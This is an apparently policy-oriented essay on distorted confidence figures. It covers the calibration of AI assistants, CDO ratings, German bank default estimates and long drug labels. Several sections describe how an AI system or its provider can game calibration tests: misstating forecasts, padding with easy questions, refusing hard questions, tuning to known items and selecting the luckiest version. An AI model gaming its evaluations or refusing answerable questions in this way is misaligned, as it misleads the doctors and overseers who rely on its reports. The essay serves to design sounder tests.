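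Other distortions can also improve a forecaster's score. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes forecasters who cancel out past errors by deliberately misstating new forecasts. Suppose it has rained on only 2 of the 9 days for which a forecaster said 30%, and rain tomorrow is almost certain. Saying 30% again would probably make the record 3 in 10, which matches the forecast exactly, but it would mislead people deciding whether to take an umbrella. The same paper shows that forecasters can score better on one recent measure by exaggerating their uncertainty.

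Hartline and colleagues propose a measure that removes these rewards. It cuts the scale from 0 to 100% into just two bands at a random point. In each band it adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes and squares the total. It adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages over all possible cuts. As in the proof for the Brier score, the expected score splits into a part that honest forecasts reduce to zero and a part that no forecast can change.

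A system that chooses an answer and then states its confidence in it can sometimes look better calibrated by choosing an answer other than the most likely one. To correct for this, Lu and colleagues add a small penalty for wrong answers, which becomes negligible in large samples.

These measures remove the incentive to lie, but they can't replace a score for resolution, because a forecaster who always states the correct base rate is calibrated. A test can guard against this by also requiring a better Brier score than the base rate would earn.

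Ranking measures such as the AUROC can supplement this but should not stand alone. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can inflate all its confidence figures by the same amount without changing its AUROC.

Testers can easily require some improvement on the base rate, since they already have the data. The required improvement should be small, because an honest system can have low resolution. But a system can meet this requirement without assessing its answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated a predictor that knew only how hard each question was and ignored the answer. It had no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.83. Such confidence figures would still help a doctor decide which questions to double-check, as the hospital's 98% and 68% did, but the assistant would attach the same confidence to two contradictory answers to the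 same question.

### Padding the test with easy questions

A provider can also hide poor calibration on hard questions by adding easy ones to the test. Suppose a system answers 900 easy questions with 99% confidence and gets 99% of them right, then answers 100 hard questions with 90% confidence and gets only half right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is zero for the easy questions and 40 points for the hard ones, but the calibration error for the whole test is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 40 = 4 points. With 9,900 easy questions instead of 900, it would be 0.4 points.

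Comparing the system with the base rate doesn't catch this. The system's Brier score for the 1,000 answers is 0.050, and the base rate would score 0.056, so the system still appears 10% better. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) similarly warns that a system that is always very confident can have a deceptively low calibration error when accuracy is high.

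The defence is to publish separate results by difficulty and by the kinds of people and questions the system serves. Bickel and colleagues did this for rain forecasts because a national average can hide local failures. In the cooler half of the year, the Weather Service's next-day forecasts improved on the base rate by 52% in the Southeast but only 28% in the northern Plains and Rockies.

Differences between groups of AI users can be far larger. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven open models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. The models' token probabilities ranked correct answers above wrong ones well in English (AUROC 0.82), but much less well in the African languages (0.60). If each model answered only the questions it was most confident about, stopping before its error rate exceeded its usual rate in English, it could answer an average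 of 7.6% of the questions in the African languages. Recalibration reduced the calibration error but not this problem, because it corrected the confidence figures without changing their order.

The cause of the gap is less clear. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched the African languages, the gap almost disappeared. When he compared questions that were equally difficult in English, most of the gap remained. But the models were also less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty, so the gap could reflect worse confidence figures or simply questions that are harder for the models in those languages. Hausa speakers are badly served either way, but a regulator deciding whether a provider has neglected a group would want to see both the raw and adjusted gaps.

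A provider that defined difficulty itself could assign the questions it got wrong to whichever difficulty level hurt its results least. Grimbly instead measured difficulty by the error rates of up to 5,226 other models on the English questions. The tested models could not influence those rates. For a hospital, the equivalent might be to have clinicians rate each question's difficulty before they see any answers.

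Reporting results separately for each group multiplies the number of checks needed. If each of 20 groups needs 850 checks in one confidence band, the tester needs 17,000. Even a perfectly calibrated system, tested on 20 independent groups at the usual 95% level, has a 64% chance of failing at least one comparison by luck. The tester can repeat any failed comparison on a new sample before drawing a conclusion. Separate results still will not reveal poor calibration in a group that nobody thought to define, such as patients whose old records are faint scans of handwritten pages.

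### Declining hard questions

Refusing difficult questions improves an assistant's score on almost every published measure. If the hospital assistant declined all 2,000 of its hard questions, its accuracy would rise from 92% to 98% and its Brier score would improve from 0.059 to 0.020, but doctors would get no help with a fifth of their questions.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues dealt with this in *Confidence Bench* by counting each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out, they argue, would have flattered the models that most often refused difficult questions. Many of the refusals had nothing to do with doubt, though. Most came from questions about exact words in books, which the models usually declined on copyright grounds.

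Free-text questions have no natural equivalent of a 25% guess, so a rule for them should require the refusal rate to be reported with the other results for each group of questions. It could also require Grimbly's measure, the share of questions a system can answer while keeping its errors within a fixed limit. With a limit of 2%, the hospital assistant that marks its answers 98% or 68% can answer 80% of questions. A version that marks everything 92% can't answer any, because its figures don't distinguish the safer answers from the rest. The measure can therefore be used to detect both refusals and uniform confidence.

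The tester also needs to use the product's wording, because a refusal rate measured under one set of instructions is a poor guide to the rate under another. Ghosh and colleagues asked their models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and separately let them pass on the same questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass earned nothing, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

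Refusing to answer is sometimes right, and a heavy penalty for it would encourage the guessing that ordinary training already rewards. Publishing the refusal rate avoids this, but leaves buyers to decide how much refusal is too much. The rate also doesn't count evasive answers. An assistant that writes "the notes raise the possibility of a reaction" has not refused, but adjudicators may have no definite claim to mark.

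### Tuning to a known test

If a provider has the test questions and their answers, it can find the ones its system gets wrong and train it to state low confidence on only those. The results will look excellent but won't show how well calibrated the system is on new questions. A published test can have the same effect by accident if its questions end up in a model's training data.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote their private questions by hand, without help from a language model. This kind of test costs a lot of effort for its size, since 50 questions in a category give a range of about ±12 points around an accuracy of 76%. It also wears out, because the researchers had to send the questions to the companies' own servers to test their models. A regulator would need a steady supply of new cases.

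Sampling from real use is often better than running a special test. Bickel and colleagues collected rain forecasts from the issuers' public websites at 6 p.m. Eastern time every day, so they tested what the public saw. They found habits that a special test might have missed. The Weather Channel avoided forecasts of 50% because it thought readers would take them as a sign of ignorance, and its forecasts eight and nine days ahead were less accurate than always forecasting the base rate. When they told the founder of CustomWeather, the other private company, about odd patterns in its longer-range forecasts, he agreed that its method needed work.

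A hospital could sample its assistant's answers in the same way, and the sample would reflect its patients and its doctors' habits. But the adjudicators would need access to confidential records, and some answers would have no clear result. Most live questions are also common ones. If doctors ask about a rare drug interaction twice a month, a complete record for the year gives only 24 cases. Hidden test cases can cover such questions, so a rule would need both live samples and hidden cases. If the provider chose which live cases to sample, it could bring back the padding.

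### Picking the version that looks best

Developers usually train many versions of a model and release one. If they choose the version with the best test result, they partly choose the luckiest. Suppose a provider has 20 versions, and each is right only 87% of the time when it states 90%. The provider checks 400 such answers from each version, using different questions. The standard error is 1.7 points, and the best of 20 results will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high. The winner will therefore appear to be right about 90% of the time, and the provider can truthfully publish that result. (If all the versions answer the same questions, their luck overlaps and the effect is smaller.)

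In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when somebody deliberately searches for a convenient model. They trained more than 2,000 ordinary prediction models on each of four datasets about loans, income and reoffending. They then kept the models whose Brier scores were within 1% of a reference model's and counted the people for whom at least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision. In a second round, the models also had to pass checks on ranking, calibration and equal treatment of groups.

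| Data | Decisions reversible, Brier score only | Decisions reversible, all checks |
|---|---|---|
| US home-equity loan applicants | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Florida defendants | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| US census incomes | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German credit applicants | 48.5% | 35.0% |

Averages could be manipulated too. On California wildfire data, climate change accounted for 32% of the risk of extreme fire growth in the reference model, but its share ranged from −11% to 48% in equally accurate models.

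These experiments did not involve language models, and the researchers steered decisions and estimates rather than calibration reports. But the same search would work on any published figure. A provider could choose the version with the lowest calibration error on the disclosed test. The extra checks would leave it fewer versions to choose from, but it could still choose.

An auditor with the training data and code can catch a developer who has edited a model by hand, but not one who has selected a model from thousands of candidates, because the disclosed code did produce the selected model. Chou and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which the developer commits to a plan for choosing the model before seeing the results. They reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards and found none that required it.

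Pre-registration suits a single analysis, such as evidence for a court case, better than a product that changes every few weeks. For an AI assistant, a cheaper defence is to test the chosen version again on new cases. In the 20-version example, the second test would give the true 87% on average. The provider would have to pay for another round of checking and might have to delay a release. It could also still discard versions until one passed both tests, though a rule could limit this by requiring it to report how many versions it had tested.

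The researchers also recommend that developers keep dated copies of their models. If a patient disputed an answer a year later, the hospital could examine the version that gave it rather than a newer one.

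## When the payer wants a low risk number: credit ratings and bank models

A firm has a reason to distort a risk figure when a favourable one brings it money or access to a market. Rating agencies and banks that use their own risk models have had this incentive for years, and researchers have measured its effects. The evidence from bank models is cleaner because German banks reported some default probabilities that changed how much capital they needed and others that did not.

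### Who pays for a rating

The company or bank that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it. Issuers want high ratings because investors then accept a lower interest rate. The agencies have long argued that they would not risk their reputations to please a client. But deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, points out that investors can take years to discover that ratings were poor, and that issuers have few alternatives, so an agency can lower its standards for some time without losing revenue.

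Regulation made high ratings more valuable. Before 2010, US regulators based capital requirements for banks, insurers and brokers partly on ratings, and some funds could buy only highly rated debt. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) gives the example of an investor who is not allowed to buy risky B-rated company loans but can buy an AAA-rated security backed by a pool of them.

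These securities are called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. The bank arranging one could use the agencies' rating software for free, so it often knew the likely result before it asked for a rating. It could also argue with the analysts about their assumptions. If they would not agree, it could pay a small fee to end the contract and go to another agency. Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the one time he refused to rate a CDO, the banker brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

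### How risky loans become an AAA slice

A CDO divides the payments from a pool of loans or bonds into slices called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranche loses money only after all the others have lost everything.

Suppose a pool contains 100 loans of $1 million each. Each loan has a 10% chance of defaulting within seven years, and lenders recover nothing from a default. The lower slices absorb the first $20 million of losses, so investors in the top $80 million lose money only if more than 20 loans default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 0.08%, which is the limit Fitch set for an AAA slice over seven years (Griffin and Tang, 2009, *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*). Four fifths of the pool can therefore be rated AAA, even though every loan in it is risky.

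Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a deep recession during the seven years. Each loan has a 28% chance of default if the recession comes and an 8% chance if it doesn't. Each loan's overall chance of default is still 0.1 × 28% + 0.9 × 8% = 10%, and the correlation between any two loans is only 0.04. But in a recession about 28 loans default, which is nearly always enough to damage the top slice. The slice's chance of a loss therefore rises more than a hundredfold, from 0.08% to almost 10%.

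An analyst who compared the 10% with the long-run default rate of similar loans would find nothing wrong with it. The mistake is in the assumption about how likely the loans are to default together, and most seven-year periods would not reveal it.

### What the agency added to its own model

Griffin and Tang obtained data from one of the three big agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. On average, 63.4% of each CDO qualified for AAA under the agency's model, but the agency rated 75.5% AAA. The other 12.1 points came from adjustments outside the model, and 84% of all adjustments were upwards.

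The agency added the most where its model's results were lowest. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the model allowed 42.6% and the agency added 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth with the highest results, the agency added almost nothing.

Agencies say that they consider factors outside the model, such as the manager's experience and any insurance. Griffin and Tang found that these explained very little of the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades up to July 2009, whereas they should have held up at least as well as the others if the agency had been using good information that the model lacked. An adjustment 10 points larger went with 21% to 38% higher odds of a worse downgrade, depending on what else the researchers controlled for.

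The agency also departed from its published default limits. Before April 2007, more than nine in ten of the AAA slices met its limit for AA but not the one for AAA. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA slices would have been rated BBB on average if the agency had followed both its model and its published limits. Their data came from one agency, and they could not rule out some unmeasured reason for the adjustments.

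A second study came closer to isolating the effect of the incentive. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two teams at the same agency that used the same model. The ratings team dealt with the banks and helped bring in business, while the surveillance team monitored CDOs after they were sold. For 355 CDOs that both teams assessed within 180 days, the surveillance team's measure of correlation was 14.9% higher on average. The surveillance team also rated the underlying loans and bonds at least one notch worse in 36.8% of cases and at least one notch better in 9.9%.

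The surveillance team's less favourable figures also predicted later downgrades. The gap between the teams was just as clear before the 2007 crisis and in CDOs whose pools were already complete, so changes in the market or the pool do not explain it. The surveillance analysts may have been better at the job, although the ratings team reportedly had more staff and higher pay. By the surveillance team's figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had an AAA slice that failed the agency's own test. The agency had not downgraded those slices by the first surveillance report, but it had had little time to act on the new figures.

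### Shopping for a rating and catering to the client

Issuers can get inflated ratings even from honest agencies. Suppose three agencies estimate a bond's default probability at 1%, 2% and 3%, and the true figure is 2%. The estimates are right on average, but an issuer that pays only for the most favourable one will publish 1%. This is called rating shopping. It works the same way as testing 20 versions of an AI model and reporting only the luckiest result. In rating catering, by contrast, an agency relaxes its standards to win or keep business.

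Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs of ratings shopping in 30,499 slices of structured debt, including CDOs and mortgage securities. After allowing for type of security and year of issue, they found that slices with a rating from only one agency were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. For AAA slices, the difference was 13.8 points. But only about 6% of the slices had a single rating, so this kind of shopping cannot explain most of the downgrades.

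Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found the opposite pattern among CDOs. AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than slices rated by only one of them. The two results are compatible, because very few of the single-rated slices that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied came from CDOs, and their data ended before many of the downgrades. Still, if issuers had only been shopping among agencies with firm standards, a second AAA rating should have indicated quality.

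Griffin and colleagues looked for catering in 716 CDOs for which they had both Moody's and S&P's assumptions. The agencies' default correlations differed by 57% on average and their default probabilities by 30%, yet they usually gave AAA ratings to slices of the same size. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's did, S&P added about 7% beyond what its own model allowed. When S&P's assumptions were 10% more generous, Moody's added about 3.5%. Each agency's adjustments also predicted its later downgrades, which suggests that the adjustments did not reflect useful extra information.

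Rating agencies also seem to have favoured large clients. Griffin and colleagues cite He, Qian and Strahan's finding that mortgage securities from larger issuers got better ratings and then performed worse. Investors demanded higher yields on these securities, so they were at least partly aware of the risk. *Are CLO Collateral and Tranche Ratings Disconnected?* (Griffin and Nickerson, 2020) also cites a 2015 paper by Efing and Hau as evidence of conflicts of interest in structured ratings.

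### Honest error about correlation

The agencies admit they assumed too little correlation but say they based their assumptions on past data. Much of the evidence fits that explanation. In the mortgage CDOs that Benmelech and Dlugosz examined, about 70% of the assets were securities backed by home loans, and most of the rest were slices of other CDOs tied to housing. About three quarters of the assets dated from 2005 and 2006. A national fall in house prices would hit nearly all of them at once, like the recession in the earlier example.

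The first study by Griffin and Tang contains figures that help to compare the two explanations:

| What backed the CDO | Average addition to the model's AAA share | AAA slices downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgages | 8.1 points | 78.6% |
| Slices of other CDOs | 14.7 points | 63.0% |
| Company loans | 16.0 points | 30.0% |
| Company bonds | 10.4 points | 24.0% |

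CDOs backed by company loans had the largest adjustments beyond the model, but mortgage CDOs, which had the smallest, did worst. This suggests that the adjustments were not the main cause of the collapse. Bad assumptions about housing probably account for most of the difference between the types. But among CDOs of the same type, larger adjustments went with worse downgrades, so honest error about housing is not the whole explanation.

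The two causes can also reinforce each other. S&P's model for CDOs of company debt once assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. In December 2005, after updating its criteria, S&P put slices of 18 CDOs on watch for a possible downgrade, and 14 of those CDOs had ratings from S&P alone. An analyst at Nomura, a Japanese bank, thought the issuers had probably chosen S&P because its model was lenient. An agency can gain business from such a mistake even when it makes it in good faith, but it would lose clients if its model were too strict.

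The research gives good reason to think that incentives biased some ratings. It cannot establish what share of the losses this bias caused, or whether any particular analyst knew a rating was too high.

### German banks and their own default probabilities

Bank capital is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Banks generally prefer to hold less of it. From 2007, the international rules known as Basel II let German banks with approved models use their own estimates of default probability to calculate how much capital they had to hold, so a lower estimate reduced the requirement.

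Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested those estimates with the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted the new approach, moving their loans to it one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved the model for each. These banks also reported default probabilities for portfolios whose models were not yet approved, but those figures did not affect capital.

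As a result, a company could borrow from two banks in the same year while only one bank's estimate had consequences. Both banks were estimating the chance of the same event, the company's default within a year, because German loan contracts normally treat a default on one loan as a default on all. Comparing the two estimates removes the effects of the company's finances and the state of the economy. The researchers also compared loans within each bank, so a bank that was optimistic about all its borrowers that year would not distort the result.

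The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. If one bank reported 2% for a company when the figure didn't affect its capital, a bank whose capital depended on the figure would typically report 1.4% to 1.6% for the same company.

The lower estimates were also less accurate. Among loans under the new approach, the default rate exceeded the reported probabilities every year from 2008 to 2012. An earlier version of the paper by Behn and colleagues puts the gap at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Among loans not yet moved to the new approach, the reported probabilities were close to the default rate in 2008 and slightly too high after that.

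Supervisors approved the models with the best records first, which counts against the objection that banks moved unusual portfolios first. Those models were slightly better at ranking borrowers by risk, so a regulator who looked only at ranking would have been satisfied with them, even though the banks' risk estimates were no longer well calibrated.

The errors were also largest where banks had most to gain. Under the Basel formula, a small cut in a very low default probability saves much more capital than the same cut in a high one. Behn and colleagues divided the loans under the new approach into four equal groups:

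| Reported default probability | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the reported one | Capital required per €100 of unsecured loan | Capital required at actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by about €34.7 billion, or 76%. Banks that were short of capital also reported lower default probabilities than better-capitalised banks did for the same company in the same year.

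Some of this could have happened unintentionally. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win the loan, so the register would fill up with optimistic estimates. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have contributed. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans with the lower reported probabilities, 8.8% on average compared with 7.9%, which suggests they knew the risk was greater. The researchers had to estimate the interest rates from other data, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

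The problem was in new loans. By 2009, loans made in the year after the reform had a shortfall 0.8 points larger than loans made in the year before it. Loan officers may have left out unfavourable impressions of a company's management or prospects, which would lower the estimate without changing the approved model. The banks do not seem to have cut the estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules, which would have been easy to spot.

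Supervisors had approved every model, and banks had to validate them each year. But supervisors examined the models one at a time, which made a pattern across banks hard to see, and they did not have the interest rates. The later Basel III rules limit banks' modelling choices and how far a model can reduce the capital they must hold.

### What the reforms changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US federal regulators to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules, which reduced how much depended on a rating. It also made rating agencies easier to sue. But it kept the issuer-pays system, in which issuers pay for their own ratings.

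Dodd-Frank's effect on accuracy is hard to isolate, partly because not all ratings had been bad. deHaan compared ratings of non-financial companies from 2004 to mid-2007 with those from the crisis and the years up to 2013. The ratings did not get worse, and most of his tests suggest that they improved after the crisis. Lenders nevertheless relied on them less in loan contracts for several years, probably because the failure of CDO ratings had damaged the agencies' reputations. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found more false warnings after Dodd-Frank and concluded that the law had made agencies too cautious, but deHaan's wider set of tests does not support that conclusion.

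Issuers paid the same agencies to rate both companies and collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), so charging issuers does not always inflate ratings. One likely difference is that investors can see when a company is in trouble, so an agency that keeps the company's rating high will look foolish. Investors find it much harder to judge a slice of a CDO.

Congress had tried another remedy in 2006, with a law meant to improve ratings by increasing competition. But Becker and Milbourn, whose work Benmelech and Dlugosz summarise, found that competition had earlier had the opposite effect. As Fitch challenged Moody's and S&P, company bond ratings became more favourable to issuers and less informative. Griffin and Nickerson cite later studies which found that new agencies gave higher ratings to commercial mortgage securities between 2009 and 2014, and that S&P gave them higher ratings in 2012 to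 regain market share.

Competition seems to work better when investors pay the new competitor. Griffin and colleagues cite research by Xia, who found that S&P's company ratings improved in response to competition from Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay.

The pandemic tested structured ratings after the reforms. Collateralised loan obligations (CLOs) are CDOs backed by company loans. Griffin and Nickerson studied 1,185 of them, with $591 billion of debt. Between March and August 2020, Moody's and S&P downgraded about a quarter of the underlying loans but only about 2% of the CLO slices. About 8% of AAA slices failed S&P's main modelling test, but S&P had not downgraded any of them or put any on watch.

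The managers of the CLOs had also made trades that improved the test results. They sold lower-rated loans and bought loans with less time left to run, which the agencies' models treat as safer. But a manager who buys two three-year loans in a row may face as much risk over six years as one who buys a six-year loan. The share of AAA slices failing the test would have been 12.5% without the shift to shorter loans and 17.25% without the sales of lower-rated loans. The study suggests that the agencies were still slow to downgrade structured debt when their own models implied a lower rating, though it covers only the first months of the shock, and failing the test does not mean that investors lost money.

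### The dispute over private credit ratings

The argument has since moved to private credit, which is lending by investment funds and other firms outside the banks and the public bond market. US insurers have bought a lot of it, and their holdings of hard-to-sell private bonds reached $807 billion in 2025 (Rosanes, 2026, *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators*). Dodd-Frank's instruction to federal regulators did not apply to insurers' capital requirements, because state regulators set them. A better rating can therefore still reduce the capital an insurer needs.

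Many of these investments have "private letter" ratings, which the agency does not publish. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, warned that ratings of loans held by US insurers might be systematically inflated. *Insurance companies use rate shopping to boost returns from private credit* (2026), a World Socialist Web Site article openly hostile to the industry, reports this warning and says that insurers linked to private equity firms relied on such ratings for a quarter of their investments in 2024. A study covered in The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) also concluded that ratings in this market systematically understate risk.

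The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, defended its supervision in a September 2026 reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren (Claims Journal, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*, 2026). It is also tightening its rules, with new checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance (Rodriguez, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*, 2026).

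Moody's has raised a related concern about rated note feeders, which put investors' money into a private credit fund and give them rated debt in return. It warned that these structures save capital but carry untested credit risk (Rosanes, 2026, *Life insurers' fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny*). Moody's competes with the smaller agencies that issue many of the private ratings, so it has an interest in the dispute too. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because they cannot compare unpublished ratings with later defaults.

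The insurers' position also complicates the case for having investors pay for ratings, which helps only if investors want accurate ones. An insurer is an investor that would lose money in a default, but it also benefits from a high rating today.

### What should depend on an AI system's confidence

A hospital that buys an AI assistant could be in the insurers' position. It wants to know which answers are wrong, but it may also want high confidence figures if they let it employ fewer people to check answers, or if a court would excuse it for relying on an answer marked 95% confident. Whoever drafts the requirement should list everyone who gains from a high figure, including the buyer, before deciding who pays for the testing.

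A proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem if the provider also earns money for high figures. Suppose the hospital pays the provider 10 cents for every answer marked 95% or more, because nobody has to check those answers. The provider also pays a Brier score penalty of $1 times the squared error. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, stating 95% instead of 80% raises the expected penalty by $1 × 0.15², or about 2 cents, so the provider gains almost 8 cents by exaggerating.

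A penalty of $5 would remove the temptation for that answer, since exaggerating would then cost about 11 cents. But exaggerating would cost only about 1 cent for an answer with a 90% chance of being right. Some answers will be close enough to the threshold for exaggeration to pay, however large the penalty is.

A reward that rises smoothly with confidence causes a different distortion. If the provider earns *b* times its stated confidence *q*, and pays *k* times the squared error, its expected gain is greatest when

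q = p + b/(2k)

where *p* is the true chance of being right. With *b* at 10 cents and *k* at $1, the provider overstates every answer by 5 points, up to the limit of 100%. A constant exaggeration is easier to detect and correct than a cluster of answers just above a threshold, but it is better to avoid rewarding high figures at all.

The law can't stop hospitals from preferring a confident assistant, but it can avoid adding to the pressure on providers to overstate confidence. Permission to sell a system should depend on how well its confidence figures match results and whether they predict better than the base rate, not on how high they are. Exemptions from human review should depend on the error rate of the answers to be exempted, measured on cases the provider did not choose.

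The rule should also require the provider to keep the original confidence figure, the recalibrated figure and the figure shown to users, and to record the reason for any manual change. Griffin and Tang could measure the CDO adjustments only because they had both the model's result and the final rating.

It would have helped German supervisors to compare the risk that banks reported with the risk implied by the interest they charged, but they did not have that comparison. AI providers may also have a second figure, such as an internal estimate used to decide which answers to send to a stronger model or a human reviewer. A regulator could compare that estimate with the confidence shown to doctors. If the internal estimate is 70% and the screen shows 95%, the provider should have to explain the difference. It might have a good explanation, such as a later check of the answer.

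Liability rules can push stated confidence up or down. If providers were protected from lawsuits over answers marked 95% or more, they would have another reason to exaggerate their confidence. If the protection instead covered answers marked below 70%, they would have a reason to mark sound answers as doubtful.

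## When blame falls only on missed risks: drug labels and rain forecasts

Drug manufacturers have a reason to list too many risks, whereas rating agencies and banks had reasons to understate them. A patient injured by a reaction that the label omits can sue the manufacturer. If the label lists a reaction that the drug doesn't cause, someone may refuse a useful medicine, but that person will rarely learn that the warning was wrong and would struggle to prove the harm in court. Some weather forecasters face a milder version of this pressure, because people complain more about unexpected rain than about carrying an umbrella they didn't need.

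### How long the lists are

Jon Duke of Indiana University and colleagues downloaded all 5,602 drug labels on a US government website on 17 December 2009 and used software to extract the adverse events. PsychiatryOnline reports that they found 534,125, including repeats within a label. When each event was counted once per label, the median label listed 49, the mean was 69.8 and the maximum was 525. More than 300 events appeared on 84 of the labels.

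A long list of side effects on a drug label doesn't prove overwarning, which means listing or exaggerating so many risks that readers can't tell which ones matter. According to Better Health, a medical blog, the 200 most commonly dispensed drugs had a median of 79 listed side effects, compared with 47 for the rest. But drugs with more users also generate more reports of side effects. Newer drugs tend to have longer lists, but they have also had stricter trials and closer monitoring.

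Comparing the same drugs in different countries avoids this problem. Kesselheim, Franklin and colleagues did this for 20 top-selling drugs in *Speaking the same language?* (2013). The median label listed 138 reactions in Canada and 84 in the UK. After adjusting for other features of the documents, they found that Canadian labels listed 50% more reactions than US ones, British labels 15% fewer and Australian labels 21% fewer. The reactions were about equally severe in all four countries.

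The drugs were the same, so most of the variation probably comes from regulators' rules and manufacturers' choices. Fear of lawsuits can't fully explain it, because US courts are known for large awards against drug companies, yet US labels fall in the middle.

### Lawsuits over missing warnings

In the United States, patients can sue a drug manufacturer under state law for failing to warn them or their doctors of a risk, and FDA approval of the label is usually no defence. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine in April 2000. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, by a method meant to put it straight into a vein. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm.

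The label warned at length that Phenergan could cause gangrene if it entered an artery. It also said that it was "usually preferable" to give irritant drugs through the tubing of a drip. But it had no specific warning about direct injection, although a drip removes almost all of the risk. The FDA had approved the label, and in 1996 it had told Wyeth to keep the existing wording on arterial injection. A jury still awarded Levine $7.4 million, before a deduction for her settlement with the clinic. The Supreme Court upheld the judgment six to three, reasoning that manufacturers are always responsible for their labels and may strengthen a warning without waiting for FDA approval.

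The Product Liability Advisory Council, an association of manufacturers, had argued in a brief that such lawsuits conflict with the FDA's goal of preventing overwarning. The FDA had made a similar argument in 2006, but the Court gave it no weight because the agency had reversed its earlier position without consulting anyone or properly explaining why.

Levine's case is a poor example of overwarning. She wanted a clear instruction instead of a vague one, and the trial record contained at least 20 reports of similar amputations since the 1960s. But a jury awards damages and doesn't rewrite labels, so other manufacturers may respond to such a verdict by adding warnings of every kind.

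A manufacturer can escape liability for omitting a warning if it shows that the FDA would have rejected the warning. The Supreme Court clarified this defence in a case about Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax. According to Justia's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), the risk of unusual thigh fractures was speculative when the FDA approved the drug in 1995. Stronger evidence emerged later, and the FDA ordered a warning in 2011. Patients who had suffered such fractures sued. Under the Court's test, as described on SCOTUSblog's page on the case, the manufacturer must have fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and the FDA must have told the manufacturer that it would not approve the warning. Lindenfeld, in *Clear Evidence Clarified*, welcomes the test as good for consumer safety and says it "dramatically limits" the defence.

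Merck proposed a fracture warning for Fosamax, and the FDA rejected it. But a federal appeals court found the rejection letter ambiguous, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to review that decision (Bloomberg Law, *Fosamax Warning Label Dispute Won't Get Renewed High Court Look*, 2025). More than 1,000 claims can continue, according to Law360. A cautious manufacturer would therefore request every plausible warning early and explicitly.

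### What long lists do to readers

Critics of long labels worry that doctors will miss the serious warnings among the trivial ones. This is plausible, but Duke and colleagues counted events and did not test what doctors remembered.

Expectation can also produce symptoms, which researchers call the nocebo effect. In a 2007 trial by Mondaini and colleagues, 44% of men who were told that a prostate drug could cause sexual side effects reported at least one, compared with 15% of men who took the same drug without being told. Some of the informed men may just have been more willing to mention problems they would have had anyway. That willingness can also lengthen the lists of side effects. A patient who reads that a drug causes headaches may blame it for an ordinary headache and report it, which gives the manufacturer another reason to keep headaches on the label.

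The best defence of full lists is that doctors search them more than they read them. A doctor whose patient develops an odd rash can look up whether the drug might be responsible, and a label limited to ten common reactions would be no help. A full list also leaves the manufacturer less freedom to decide which risks are too minor to mention. The Fosamax fractures show that a speculative risk can turn out to be real. These are good reasons for keeping the full list somewhere, but not for giving every item the same prominence.

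### The FDA's attempts to cut warnings

The FDA has tried to shorten the lists. It advises that labels generally leave out events equally common with a placebo, include only events the drug could plausibly have caused, and put the more important ones first. The UCSF School of Pharmacy notes that this advice isn't binding. It also reports that labels in the FDA's 2006 format listed more events than other labels, although the FDA applied that format first to newer drugs, which tend to have longer lists anyway.

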